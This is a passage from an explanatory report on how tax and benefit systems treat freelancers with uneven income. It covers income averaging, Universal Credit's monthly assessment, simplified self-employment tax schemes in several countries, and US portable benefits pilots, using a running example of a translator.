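Income averaging, which taxes people on their average income over several years, would remove the penalty. But it would save Ana only 2,000, when her income in year three was 20,000 below her average for the first two years, and she may have to wait a year or more for the saving. A translator whose income varies between 20,000 and 38,000 would save nothing, because that whole range falls in the same tax band. The main argument for averaging is fairness between people with the same average income, and it does little to insure anyone against a bad year.

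### Vickrey's running total

How late the money arrives depends on the method. From 1928 to 1932, Wisconsin taxed people on their average income over the last three years. Under that rule, Ana would owe 5,000 in year three, rather than the 3,000 due under an ordinary annual tax. When incomes collapsed in the Depression, people objected to paying tax in bad years on money they had earned in good ones, and the state dropped the rule. It had also struggled to collect from people who moved away.

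Vickrey (1939), in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes*, proposed a way round this called cumulative averaging. Each year the taxpayer would:

1. add up all income since averaging began, plus interest on the tax already paid;
2. find the steady yearly income that would have produced the same total;
3. look up the tax, with interest, that someone on that steady income would have paid so far;
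4. subtract the tax already paid, with interest, and pay the rest.

Vickrey's calculation includes interest because someone who postpones a tax bill can invest the money in the meantime. The interest puts people who pay promptly on the same footing, so Ana would have no tax reason to hold back a December invoice.

Leaving out interest, her bills would be:

| | Income | Annual tax | Cumulative averaging |
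|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 48,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Year two | 52,000 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Year three | 30,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Year four | 44,000 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Total | 174,000 | 22,200 | 20,200 |

By the end of year three her average income has dropped to 43,333. Three years at that income would cost 15,000 in tax, and she has already paid 14,000, so she owes 1,000. The whole saving arrives with the bill for her worst year. Vickrey also gave a general formula, which in simplified form is:

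tax due = tax on average income + marginal rate × (this year's income − average income)

For year three that is 5,000 + 0.3 × (30,000 − 43,333), which is again 1,000. Vickrey showed that if tax rates stay the same, someone whose income is below their average never owes more than they would under an annual tax.

The main drawback in 1939 was paperwork, because the Treasury would have needed a separate tax table for each number of years people had been averaging their income. A computer could easily handle those calculations now. Marriage and divorce are harder to handle, because the tax office would have to combine or split two people's income histories.

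### What Americans got instead

In 1964 Congress adopted a cruder form of averaging. Under the rules in force from 1970, taxpayers could average only the part of their income above 120 percent of their yearly average for the previous four years, and only if that part exceeded $3,000. To find the tax on that part, they added a fifth of it to the rest of their income, calculated how much this raised their tax, and multiplied the increase by five.

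Schmalbeck illustrates this with a tax of 10 percent on income up to $10,000 and 20 percent above that. Someone earns $20,000 in total over four years and then $30,000 in the fifth. The average over the first four years was $5,000, and fifth-year income above 120 percent of that, or $6,000, qualifies for averaging. That amount is $24,000. A fifth of it, $4,800, would add $560 in tax on top of the first $6,000 of income. Multiplying $560 by five gives $2,800, and adding the $600 due on the first $6,000 brings the fifth-year bill to $3,400, compared with $5,000 without averaging. Perfect averaging would have cut it to $3,000.

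The rule did nothing for someone whose income had just fallen. Ana would have got no relief in year three or year four. She averaged 46,500 over the four years before year four, counting her last year on a salary, so she would have needed to earn more than 58,800 in year four to qualify.

Steuerle, McHugh and Sunley (1977), in *Income Averaging*, followed a sample of American taxpayers from 1967 to 1971 and found that the relief from averaging went mainly to people whose incomes were rising. About a third of those who averaged in one year did so again the next, which would be unlikely if their high income in the first year had been a one-off. Around 60 percent of those who averaged in 1971 had wages more than $3,000 above their earlier average, while about 15 percent had a comparable rise in business profits. Inflation also helped people qualify, since the number eligible halved when the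 researchers restated incomes in constant dollars.

The $3,000 minimum also worked against low earners. Someone earning $10,000 needed a rise of 91 percent over their previous average to qualify, compared with 28 percent for someone earning $50,000. Only 31 percent of eligible taxpayers in the sample used the scheme, including one of the 35 with incomes between $7,000 and $10,000 and 20 of the 25 with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000. These groups are tiny and the sample left out people who had married or divorced, so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, it is plausible that people with accountants were more likely to fill in a complicated form.

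By 1981 Americans were using income averaging on more than 6.5 million tax returns and saving about $3.9 billion, or roughly $600 per return. Steuerle and colleagues thought abolishing it might be the simplest and fairest option, and Schmalbeck reached a similar conclusion. Congress cut it back in 1984 to reduce the deficit and repealed it in the Tax Reform Act of 1986.

That act also left much less for averaging to correct. The old system had 15 brackets, with rates from 11 to 50 percent (Bureau of National Affairs, *Comparison of Current Law and Tax Reform Act of 1986*, 1986), and the new one had two rates, 15 and 28 percent (Lehman and Phelps, *Tax Reform Act of 1986*). Canada dropped averaging soon afterwards, to simplify the tax code and because its federal brackets had fallen from ten to three, but governments have since added new brackets (Wen and Gordon). In the longer *A Question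 of Fairness* (2017), Gordon and Wen argue for bringing averaging back in Canada because they find that the penalty is relatively largest for low earners, self-employed people without a company, and people with capital gains.

Having fewer tax brackets doesn't remove the problem, since Ana pays a penalty even with only two rates. The gap between the rates matters more than the number of brackets. If the rates were 15 and 28 percent, with the same boundary at 40,000, her penalty would be 1,300 instead of 2,000.

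### Farmers and artists

Some groups kept income averaging or got it back. In the United States, it partly returned for farmers in 1997 and fishermen in 2004, according to Wikipedia's *Tax Reform Act of 1986*. They can spread some or all of a good year's farming or fishing income equally over the previous three years and pay those years' rates. If translators could do this, Ana would save the most by spreading 4,000 of her year-four income, about 1,333 to each earlier year. Only the part assigned to year three would fall into a lower tax band, so she would save about 267, and the saving would come a year after she needed it.

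Australia lets "special professionals" average their income for tax. *Income averaging for special professionals 2021* (2021), a guide from the tax office (ATO), lists authors, artists, composers, inventors, performers, production associates and sportspeople. They become eligible in the first year that their taxable professional income exceeds A$2,500, according to ATO's *Income averaging for special professionals 2023* (2023). They pay less tax when their professional income is well above its average and normal rates when it is not, according to *What is Income Averaging?* from AGSC, a guild of screen composers. A bad year still helps later because it lowers the average, so more of the next good year's income is taxed at the reduced rate.

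The scheme suits a novelist who earns little for four years and then sells a book, but it would do almost nothing for Ana, whose 44,000 in year four is barely above her freelance average. An arts accountant quoted in ArtsHub's *Income averaging* says the benefit is greatest in the first year, to encourage people to keep producing original work. That aim is reasonable for arts policy but has little to do with protecting people from a fall in income.

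Restricting the scheme to certain occupations also creates awkward boundaries. The ATO's *Income averaging for special professionals 2016* (2016) says that journalists and graphic artists don't qualify through ordinary employment alone. A literary translator might count as an author, while someone who translates appliance manuals for an agency would find it harder to qualify, even if their incomes were equally uneven.

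### A month at a time: Universal Credit

The counting period matters more for people on low incomes, because means-tested benefits usually shrink much faster than tax rises as they earn more. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age with low incomes, counts earnings month by month:

monthly payment = maximum award − 55% of that month's earnings

Earnings here means income after tax and business expenses. Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn some money before the reduction starts. Self-employed claimants report the money they received and the expenses they paid that month, so when a client pays late, the income counts in a later month.

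After a start-up period of up to a year, most claimants whose main work is self-employment are also subject to a minimum income floor. If they earn less than the floor, the benefits office calculates their payment as if they had earned that amount. The floor is usually the pay for 35 hours a week at the minimum wage, or roughly £1,700 a month after tax in 2026. It is lower for people whose caring duties limit their hours.

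Two hypothetical freelancers each have a maximum award of £1,200 and earn £3,000 over two months. One earns £1,500 each month, and the other earns nothing in the first month and £3,000 in the second.

| | £1,500, then £1,500 | £0, then £3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | £375 + £375 = £750 | £1,200 + £0 = £1,200 |
| Floor of £1,700 | £265 + £265 = £530 | £265 + £0 = £265 |

Without the floor, the uneven earner gets £450 more than the steady one, because the office assesses each month separately. With the floor, the uneven earner gets half as much as the steady one. The office assumes earnings of £1,700 in the month with no earnings and counts £3,000 in the other, so it treats someone who earned £3,000 over the two months as if they had earned £4,700.

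Under a separate rule on surplus earnings, the office carries some of a very good month's earnings into the next month. In recent years, the rule has applied to earnings more than £2,500 above the point where the award runs out. With a maximum award of £1,200, the award runs out at about £2,180, so the rule starts at roughly £4,680. If a freelancer in the start-up year earned £6,000 in January and nothing in February, as Ana did in year three, about £1,320 would carry forward and reduce the February payment from £1,200 to about £475. The rule counts earnings from good months against later awards, but doesn't help someone whose bad month came first. Trading losses do carry forward, though the floor can cancel the benefit.

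Suppose Ana's year-three figures were in pounds and after tax, she had few savings, and her maximum award was also £1,200. Leaving aside surplus earnings, she would get £5,175 over the year without the floor and £1,325 with it. If the office assessed her income over the whole year, her average of £2,500 a month would be too high for any payment.

The floor is designed to discourage low earnings. Without it, Ana could take September off and collect £1,200, and the public could end up indefinitely supporting a business that earns next to nothing. In 2019 the High Court rejected a self-employed woman's claim that the floor was unlawful. But the floor also penalises people who earn enough over the year but are paid unevenly. The government could distinguish them from low earners by comparing the floor with average earnings over several months. In the two-month example, both freelancers would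 then get £530.

Counting income monthly can cause problems even when pay is regular. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four single mothers whose monthly paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods. When a payday moved because of a weekend or bank holiday, the benefits office counted two months' wages in one period and none in another. Their payments swung sharply, and they lost part of the earnings they were allowed to keep. The government changed the rules to let officials move a monthly wage into the right period. That change doesn't solve the problem for freelancers with several clients, because they have no regular payday.

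In 2018 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, expected the floor to save the government more than £1 billion a year by the early 2020s. This spending forecast doesn't show how much of the money would be withheld from failing businesses and how much from viable ones with uneven income.

### Paying quickly or treating equal totals equally

Britain's tax credits, which Universal Credit replaced, counted income over the whole tax year. Two families with the same yearly income could in principle get the same amount, however unevenly they earned that income. But families needed the money before their income for the year was known, so the tax office paid provisional awards and corrected them afterwards. In the first year, 2003–04, it overpaid about £2 billion and then tried to recover money that many families had already spent.

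From 2006 the UK government avoided most demands for repayment of tax credits by ignoring increases in income of up to £25,000 from one year to the next. That made payments more predictable, but a family whose income had just risen could now get far more than a family that had earned the higher amount all along.

With a short period, support arrives quickly in an empty month, but people with equal yearly incomes can receive very different amounts. A long period treats them equally, but they may be paid late or have to return money. A running total like Vickrey's could soften that choice. The office could pay the uneven freelancer £1,200 in the empty month, recalculate on both months' income, and reclaim £450 in the month when £3,000 came in. Repaying it then would be much easier than repaying it a year later, possibly in another empty month. But if the £3,000 came first, the freelancer would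 get only £750 in the empty month and would need to have saved some of the earlier income.

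## Does simpler taxation make contract work more secure?

A contractor has to supply the figures, whatever period the tax office uses. An employer records an employee's pay, withholds the tax and sends it to the tax office each payday. Ana has to keep receipts for her costs, estimate her tax before she knows her income, and pay it in instalments.

Ana also pays both halves of social contributions. An American employer withholds 7.65 percent of most wages for the state pension and health cover for older people, and pays the same amount again. An employee earning $30,000 has $2,295 withheld, while Ana would owe about $4,240 on a profit of $30,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because employers can recover much of their half by paying lower wages. But employees never have to set the money aside themselves, as Ana does.

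American contractors make up to four advance tax payments a year. The Taxpayer Advocate Service is an independent office within the tax authority. Its *Voluntary Withholding in the TAS Act* (2025) says contractors often have trouble making these payments and can face penalties. Some also can't pay the bill at the end of the year. The service's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) adds that some of them haven't saved enough. Neither document estimates how many people this affects or how many hours the paperwork takes.

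Unstable income makes advance tax payments harder to get right. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) notes that Americans can avoid penalties by prepaying as much tax as they owed the previous year. Under the simple progressive tax used earlier, Ana owes 7,600 for year two and 3,000 for year three. If she follows this rule in year three, her worst year, she prepays 4,600 too much and gets it back only after filing her return. If she prepays less, she has to estimate her income and may face a penalty if her estimate is too low.

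France has a similar problem. According to Urssaf's *Comprendre les cotisations* (2026), a guide from the agency that collects social contributions, an ordinary self-employed person's first payment schedule for 2027 depends on their 2025 income. Urssaf corrects the schedule once it knows their 2026 income.

### Four simpler schemes

Governments have simplified these payments by charging a fixed monthly amount, taking a percentage of turnover (what clients pay, before costs), or having a bank or platform withhold the money.

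| | Payment | Yearly turnover limit | People enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: MEI | R$81.05 a month, plus up to R$6 | R$81,000 | 16.75 million |
| France: micro-entrepreneur | 12.3–25.6% of turnover for most activities, plus income tax | €83,600 for services, €203,100 for goods | Over 2.0 million |
| Italy: flat-rate regime | 15% of a set share of turnover (5% for new businesses), plus social contributions | €85,000 | 2.03 million |
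| Estonia: entrepreneur account | 20% of receipts, or more with a funded pension | €40,000 | Over 30,000 |

Brazil's MEI ("individual micro-entrepreneur") scheme lets people with at most one employee pay tax and social insurance in a single monthly bill. The main charge is 5 percent of the minimum wage, regardless of earnings, according to FecomercioSP's *Expresso MEI* (2026). Membership grew by 9.5 percent in the year to December 2025, according to *Relatório Universo MEI e MPE* (2025) from Sebrae, an agency that supports small businesses. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that the government has asked Congress to raise the scheme's annual revenue limit to R$110,000 in 2027 and R$140,000 in 2028.

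French micro-entrepreneurs declare their turnover every month or quarter and pay a percentage of it in social contributions. Cnav's *La détermination des droits à la retraite des micro-entrepreneurs* (2026), a circular from the state pension fund, lists the rates: 12.3 percent for selling goods, 21.2 percent for craft and commercial services, and 25.6 percent for other services, such as translation. If Ana paid monthly, she would owe 1,024 on the 4,000 she received in April and nothing for May. About two thirds of her contributions would go towards her pension. Service Public (2026), an official information site, gives the turnover limits, which apply until 2028.

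Italy's regime replaces ordinary income tax, whose rates start at 23 percent. The tax office treats a set share of each member's turnover as income, 78 percent for most professionals, whatever their real costs. Ignoring deductions for social contributions, a professional with a turnover of €50,000 would have a taxable income of €39,000 and owe 15 percent of it, or €5,850. According to Court of Auditors figures in Il Sole 24 Ore's article *VAT-registered businesses*, 936,000 members have a turnover of no more than €20,000.

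In Estonia, people can be paid into an entrepreneur account, and the bank takes 20 percent of each payment as tax when it arrives. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Entrepreneur account* explains that 8 percentage points are income tax and 12 are social tax. Users file no tax returns for this income and cannot deduct expenses. LHV is the only bank that offers the account, and its *Over 30,000 people now use the Entrepreneur Account* reports that just over €50 million passed through these accounts in a year. That averages only about €1,700 per user, so most people probably use the account for a sideline.

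Even a simplified scheme leaves some paperwork. In a survey by Portail Auto-Entrepreneur (2025), a private service provider, 37 percent of French micro-entrepreneurs reported regular stress from paperwork and another 6 percent reported daily stress. The survey is weak evidence, because people who struggle with forms have more reason to use such a service.

### What happens to the tax in a bad year?

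A percentage of turnover is easy to calculate, but it ignores costs. Suppose Ana has fixed costs of 10,000 a year for software, insurance and a rented desk, and her usual income figures are her profit. The table compares a 10 percent turnover tax with the earlier progressive tax:

| | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 62,000 | 40,000 |
| Profit | 52,000 | 30,000 |
| Turnover tax | 6,200 (11.9% of profit) | 4,000 (13.3% of profit) |
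| Progressive tax | 7,600 (14.6% of profit) | 3,000 (10% of profit) |

Her profit falls by 22,000. The progressive tax falls by 4,600, which offsets about a fifth of the loss, while the turnover tax falls by only 2,200. Over all four years she would pay a similar total under either system, 21,400 in turnover tax or 22,200 in progressive tax, but with the turnover tax she would pay more of that total when she can least afford it. In an even worse year, with a turnover of 11,000, she would make a profit of 1,000 and owe 1,100 in turnover tax.

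Fixed costs cause this problem. If costs rose and fell in proportion to turnover, the tax would take a constant share of profit, though a progressive tax would take a smaller share when profit fell. Translators lose little because they have few costs, but a driver who has to repay a car loan every month could lose much more.

A French micro-entrepreneur's contributions fall as soon as turnover does, whereas an ordinary self-employed person may still be paying contributions based on income from a better year. For someone with low costs and little saved, paying nothing in a month with no turnover may matter more than a lower yearly bill.

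Brazil's fixed MEI payment doesn't fall when income does. It comes to about R$973 a year, or 1.2 percent of turnover at the R$81,000 limit and 4.9 percent at R$20,000. These amounts are small, but under the rules in Receita Federal's *Exclusão do Simples Nacional* (2026), the tax authority can start removing people with unpaid debts from the wider simplified system that MEI belongs to. Bora Investir (2026) reports that the authority sent exclusion notices to 404,000 MEI members in March. Some may just have forgotten to pay, but a fixed bill makes it easier to fall into debt when income drops.

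### Staying below the limit

Italian freelancers whose turnover exceeds €85,000 leave the flat-rate regime the next year, and those who exceed €100,000 leave at once. This gives them a reason to keep their turnover just below €85,000. The Court of Auditors counted 81,000 members with turnover between €80,000 and €85,000, and 276,000 between €50,000 and €80,000, an average of 46,000 for every €5,000. The number of people would normally fall as turnover rises, so the crowding just below €85,000 is probably a response to the limit.

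Members had also clustered just below the previous limit of €65,000. When the government raised the limit in 2023, they could earn more without leaving the regime, which made the change more expensive than forecast. The counts don't show whether these people had turned down work, delayed invoices or hidden sales.

Brazil has better evidence of hidden sales. In 2024 the tax authority began checking MEI members' declarations against card payments and Pix, the country's instant payment system. According to Correio da Manhã (2026), it then removed about 570,000 members for exceeding the limit, almost 30 times as many as in the previous period. That is roughly 4 percent of members, though some may have passed the limit without noticing. According to Sebrae, the authority has also been able to count money that members receive in their own name since October 2025.

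Hiding or delaying income also weakens any insurance that relies on tax records. Suppose a freelancer normally earns 95,000 but reports 84,000 to stay below a limit, and then has a year at 60,000. Their income has fallen to 63 percent of its usual level, but only to 71 percent according to tax records. A scheme that pays only when income falls below 70 percent of its usual level, as Italy's ISCRO does, would reject the claim.

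### New businesses or relabelled employees?

High enrolment doesn't prove that simple schemes bring informal workers into the tax system. France has 1.8 million more self-employed people outside farming than in 2008, just before it introduced the micro-entrepreneur regime. Insee, the national statistics office, puts the rise at 86 percent. But there are over 2.0 million micro-entrepreneurs, according to *Earned Incomes of Self-Employed in 2024* (Diakhaté, 2026). The number of self-employed people not in the regime must therefore have fallen by roughly 200,000, which suggests that some micro-entrepreneurs would have registered anyway under the old rules.

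Insee found that only 28 percent of those who registered in 2018 were still in business five years later, and about three in ten of that 28 percent also had other paid work.

In Italy, 48.5 percent of new VAT registrations in 2025 were under the flat-rate regime, according to the Osservatorio partite Iva (2026). Yet the Court of Auditors says nobody has systematically compared the tax the regime raises with what the state would have collected without it, so it is unclear whether the regime has led people to declare income they had been hiding or mainly cut tax for people who already declared theirs.

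Some registrations may also be disguised employment. A firm that replaces an employee with a contractor no longer pays employer contributions, and a simple, lightly taxed regime makes the change easier for the worker to accept. An amendment before France's Assemblée nationale cites the delivery company Deliveroo, which had to pay Urssaf €9.7 million in 2022 for concealing the employment of more than 2,000 riders. The case shows that some employees are labelled as contractors, but not how common this is. Il Sole 24 Ore suggests checking how many of the 155,000 lawyers and 70,000 architects in Italy's regime work almost entirely for one practice.

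Italy bars people from the regime if they work mainly for a recent employer. Estonia instead removes the financial gain by bringing the total tax close to that on a salary. A company that pays €100 for a service into an entrepreneur account owes another €28.20 in tax, and the worker keeps €80 at most. This also penalises genuine contractors whose clients are companies. Ana's clients are translation agencies, so she would gain little from the account, and she would exceed the €40,000 limit in every year except her worst.

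### Small contributions, small benefits

Low contributions leave contractors with more money now but often less protection later. A Brazilian hairdresser who earns R$5,000 a month and pays only the standard MEI charge builds up rights to sickness pay and a pension worth one minimum wage, currently R$1,621, or about a third of her or his income. The charge does not cover unemployment insurance.

In France, pension rights depend on the contributions people pay. According to a guide from the Ville de Versailles, someone with no turnover builds up no pension rights, and a micro-entrepreneur in craft or commercial services needs a turnover of about €14,000 in 2026 to earn a full year of pension credit. Turnover is counted over the whole year, so a worker can have a few months without any and still earn full credit if the other months bring in enough. But Diakhaté reports that micro-entrepreneurs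 earned an average of only €680 a month from their business in 2024, compared with €4,150 for other self-employed people. Micro-entrepreneurs without another job are likely to end up with small pensions.

Under Estonian law, the social tax from an entrepreneur account counts towards pensions, health insurance and family benefits (Riigi Teataja, 2024). But health insurance has a monthly test, which in 2026 requires someone who relies on the account alone to receive at least €2,436.50. If Ana's figures were receipts in euros, she would pass in only seven months of year three and have gaps in her cover. A colleague who received the same €30,000 in equal monthly amounts would be insured all year.

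### Withholding through platforms

Making contributions simple to pay doesn't help workers who never pay them. HCFiPS (2026), a French advisory council on the funding of social protection, compared what micro-entrepreneurs declared to Urssaf with what platforms had paid them in 2024. It found that 71 percent had declared less than the platforms recorded, and 41 percent had declared nothing. Urssaf lost 47 percent of the contributions due on platform work, and 82 percent in delivery. Among micro-entrepreneurs in general, it lost around a fifth.

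France has therefore decided to make platforms collect contributions. Each month, a platform sends Urssaf a list of its workers, and Urssaf replies with the rate for each registered micro-entrepreneur. At the end of the following month, the platform reports what each of them earned and hands over the contributions it has withheld. Eight platforms, including Uber Eats, were due to start in April 2026. According to Bazin's *Amendement n° AS1748*, the requirement extends to all platforms on 1 January 2027. At first it will not cover people who have never registered with Urssaf.

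A delivery rider who earns €1,000 a month and has declared nothing would lose €212 of it to withholding. That is a lot for someone on a low income, but the rider would start to earn pension rights and would no longer risk a large bill for unpaid contributions. Withholding doesn't settle whether the rider should be an employee, in which case the platform would also owe contributions.

In the United States, a bill introduced in February 2026 by Senators Crapo and Wyden would let contractors and clients agree that the client will withhold tax. Existing law lets the Treasury permit this, but Fox Rothschild notes that the tax authority has never issued the necessary guidance. Companies may worry that withholding a contractor's tax would make the contractor look like an employee. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants the tax authority to confirm that it would not treat a withholding agreement as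 evidence of employment.

A voluntary scheme would suit contractors who want help setting money aside, but those who prefer to keep the cash, or don't intend to declare it, would stay out. It could also take too much from people with high costs. If a driver receives 4,000 and spends 2,000 on fuel and the car, withholding 10 percent of receipts takes 20 percent of the profit. The driver could claim back any overpayment, but only after filing a tax return.

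### When tax records can support insurance

Some simple tax schemes already produce the frequent income reports that income-drop insurance needs. Most self-employed people in France declare their income once a year, but micro-entrepreneurs report their turnover monthly or quarterly, according to the tax authority's website, impots.gouv.fr. An insurer with access to those reports could see by the summer of year three that Ana's turnover had fallen to 4,000 in the second quarter. It could also collect its premium as a small addition to the percentage she already pays.

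Turnover records are limited as a trigger because they don't show a rise in costs, and a freelancer who reports their own turnover can still delay an invoice. Platform reports are harder to manipulate, but they leave out private clients. Brazil's fixed payment is much less useful because it shows only that someone has paid for the month, not what they earned.

Good records are also of little use if the rules prevent people from claiming benefits. An Estonian bank can see when an entrepreneur account has received nothing for a month. But Estonia treats having the account as a form of employment, so the account holder cannot register as unemployed.

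## What have voluntary portable benefits accounts achieved?

Supporters of portable benefits in the United States want companies to pay into accounts that hold money for the worker, unlike Estonia's entrepreneur accounts, which collect tax for the state. The worker owns the account and keeps it when a project ends or a client leaves. By July 2026, ten states had passed laws to encourage these accounts, but none of the laws requires companies to contribute. The best evidence comes from three pilots run by the food-delivery platform DoorDash, in which couriers typically received a few hundred dollars.

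### How the accounts work

The Alabama Department of Revenue's guide *Portable Benefit Accounts* describes a typical arrangement. A contractor opens an account with a bank, an investment firm, or a technology company that works through either. Clients, platforms and the contractor can all pay in. The money is meant for retirement or for health, life or disability insurance.

A client can add its own money or, if the contractor agrees in writing, withhold part of the contractor's pay. The contractor can stop the withholding at any time. If Ana invoices 1,000 and the agency adds 40, she is 40 better off, although the agency could offer a lower fee for the next job. If the agency instead withholds 40 from her pay, it only helps her save money she has already earned.

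Before these laws, companies could contribute, but at some legal risk. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Georgia Enables Gig Worker Benefit Funds Without Status Change* (2026), state and federal laws have traditionally treated benefits as evidence that a worker is an employee. A platform that helped to pay for a courier's health insurance could therefore strengthen the courier's case for a minimum wage and unemployment insurance. The new laws stop courts from counting a contribution as evidence of employment, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour. A court can still decide that the courier is an employee based on other evidence, such as how closely the platform controls the work.

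### Utah and Alabama

Utah passed the first of these laws in 2023, and Tennessee and Alabama followed in 2025. The campaign group behind Americans for Prosperity's *States Lead the Way on Portable Benefits and Flexible Work* lists Wyoming, Idaho, Georgia, Kansas and West Virginia for 2026, and Palagashvili adds New Hampshire and Louisiana. The laws differ in what the money can buy, as one can see by comparing Utah Legislature's *Portable Benefit Plan* (2023) with Alabama Legislature's *Portable Benefits Act* (2025):

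| | Utah | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| What companies pay into | A plan that offers insurance | An account the contractor owns |
| Intended uses | Regulated insurance products | Health, disability and life insurance, retirement |
| Who can run it | Public or private bodies | Banks, investment firms and technology companies working with them |
| State tax relief | None | Full deduction for company and contractor |
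| Effect on employment status | Contributions don't count as evidence | Contributions don't count as evidence |

Utah's law is closer to insurance. Its definition includes products under the state's unemployment insurance law, so in principle someone could offer contractors cover for months without work. But the law doesn't create such a plan, and a voluntary one would be prone to adverse selection. About a year after the law passed, The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reported that Stride, a portable benefits provider, had made its first partnership in the state, with the delivery company Shipt.

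Alabama was the first state to give tax relief to both companies and contractors, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The relief is modest because it applies only to state income tax. At a rate of 5 percent, a contractor with $2,000 in contributions would save $100.

Georgia is more permissive about spending. The Georgia General Assembly's *Voluntary Portable Benefit Plan Act* (2026) lets contractors use their accounts for "other expenses" of their choice. This flexibility suits people with unstable income, who may need rent money more than dental cover in a month without work. It also makes the account harder to distinguish from ordinary savings.

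State laws can't settle how federal courts and agencies treat the contributions. JD Supra's *A Win-Win for Independent Contractors and Hiring Companies* warns that this remains unclear under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Two bills in Congress would resolve this. One, the *Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act*, would stop portable benefits from counting towards employee status under any federal law. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced it in July 2025, and its last recorded step was referral to the committee he chairs.

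The House version has advanced further. According to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Modern Worker Security Act* (2025), a committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 16 in July 2025, and in February 2026 it joined the list of bills awaiting a vote by the full House. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

### What did DoorDash pay?

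DoorDash's first pilot began in Pennsylvania in April 2024. To qualify, couriers had to complete at least 100 deliveries and earn at least $1,000 before tips between April and June. Those who opened an account with Stride by the end of July received 4 percent of their pre-tip earnings. DoorDash planned to run the pilot for six months but extended it to March 2025 for couriers who were still active, according to Commonwealth Foundation's *Portable Benefits for Gig-Workers*.

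The Georgia pilot also required earnings of $1,000 in one quarter and paid 4 percent, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Maryland's rules were much like Pennsylvania's. The results for Georgia come from DoorDash's *Flexible Benefits for Flexible Work* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* (2026), and those for Maryland from BW Research's *DoorDash Maryland Portable Benefits Pilot Program* (2026):

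| | Pennsylvania | Georgia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | April 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
| Couriers enrolled | 4,400 | About 5,500 | Over 4,000 |
| Average per courier | Nearly $400 over a year (estimate) | $163 over six months | About $200 for six months' work |
| Stated use: time off | 32% | 31% | 35% |
| Stated use: emergency savings | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Stated use: health, dental and vision | 10% | 7% | 6% |
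| Stated use: retirement | 4% | 6% | 9% |

Only 23 percent of eligible couriers in Pennsylvania and about a fifth in Maryland enrolled, although DoorDash was offering free money. In Pennsylvania the rate ranged from 17 percent in Philadelphia to 47 percent in Altoona, where only 104 couriers were eligible. The British payroll trials make these low rates less surprising, because few workers in those trials used a savings account unless their employer enrolled them automatically. Some couriers may also have decided that the sums weren't worth the trouble.

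The $400 figure for Pennsylvania was projected from the early months and may be too high. The average monthly contribution fell from $33 in August 2024 to $28 in October, according to the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights and opposes the scheme. Governing's *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits* (2026) puts DoorDash's contributions at more than $1.3 million. If that total covers the whole pilot, it comes to about $295 for each courier who enrolled.

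Averages also hide large differences between couriers. In Pennsylvania, the top 10% of earners received more than $580 and the top 1% more than $1,000, according to DoorDash's *New Report Highlights the Impact of Portable Benefits Pilot Program in Pennsylvania* (2025). Half of the couriers in Maryland received $157 or less.

DoorDash's 4 percent contribution was calculated on pay before tips, so it was a smaller share of workers' total pay. The National Employment Law Project cites research that found delivery workers averaged $8.96 an hour before tips and $18.94 with them. For a courier earning those averages, DoorDash would contribute 36 cents an hour, or just under 2 percent of total pay. The $157 in Maryland would replace about eight hours of that courier's earnings, including tips.

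In Pennsylvania and Maryland, the figures on how couriers used the money show only what they planned to do with money they moved to their bank accounts. Nobody checked how they spent it, so someone who chose "time off" may have used the money for something else, such as a phone bill.

### Did couriers become more secure?

DoorDash commissioned all three evaluations. None had a control group, so they can't show whether the accounts helped couriers cope with a bad month. Couriers who signed up may have been unusually interested in saving, or may have worked more.

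Survey results varied widely between evaluations. In the first Pennsylvania survey, 27 percent of participants said the programme had improved their financial security and 67 percent reported no change. In Maryland, 74 percent said they felt more secure. BW Research reports figures similar to Maryland's for Georgia and for the final Pennsylvania survey.

Much of the difference may come from the answers available to participants. The Maryland results list only four: a lot less secure, less secure, more secure and a lot more secure. With no neutral answer, people who had noticed no change had to choose between more and less secure. That would also explain why 26 percent said receiving extra money had left them less secure. The first survey, which recorded "no change", is probably a better guide to what participants thought.

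DoorDash ran the Maryland survey itself and got answers from 294 of more than 4,000 participants. Even the simple facts in the survey are approximate, since two questions gave conflicting figures, 23 and 31 percent, for how many had spent none of their money.

The surveys also asked what legal status couriers wanted. In Pennsylvania, 82 percent preferred the pilot's benefits with their current flexibility to better benefits with less flexibility, as did 74 percent in Maryland. The answers show that couriers value choosing their own hours, but the question assumes that better benefits would reduce that freedom. Padin (2025) disputes this assumption in *Empowering the Modern Worker*, testimony for the National Employment Law Project, citing a staffing agency whose nurses are employees but book their own shifts through an app.

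When the Maryland survey offered a simple choice, 30 percent said that companies should have to treat app-based workers as employees. That share fell to 14 percent when the survey added the option of contractor status with compulsory contributions to an account. Some couriers evidently want more protection and don't mind which legal form it takes. But they chose an option with compulsory contributions, which the state laws don't provide for.

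If DoorDash had invited a random half of the eligible couriers to join, comparing the two halves' savings, overdrafts and missed bills a year later would have shown whether the accounts helped.

### What would 4 percent do for Ana?

Suppose all of Ana's clients add 4 percent to her fees and she leaves the money alone until year three:

| | Income | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 48,000 | 1,920 |
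| Year two | 52,000 | 2,080 |
| Year three | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| Year four | 44,000 | 1,760 |

She starts year three with 4,000. This is slightly more than the 3,500 buffer she would need to even out her monthly income that year, but it would cover only a fifth of the year's 20,000 fall in income.

Her clients' contributions also fall with her income. They average 2,000 in the two good years and drop to 1,200 in year three, which raises her loss for the year from 20,000 to 20,800. She gets no contributions in her four empty months. If her bad year had come first, she would have had only that year's 1,200 to draw on.

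These figures are optimistic because they assume every client contributes. If Ana gets her work equally from five agencies and only one takes part, she starts year three with 800.

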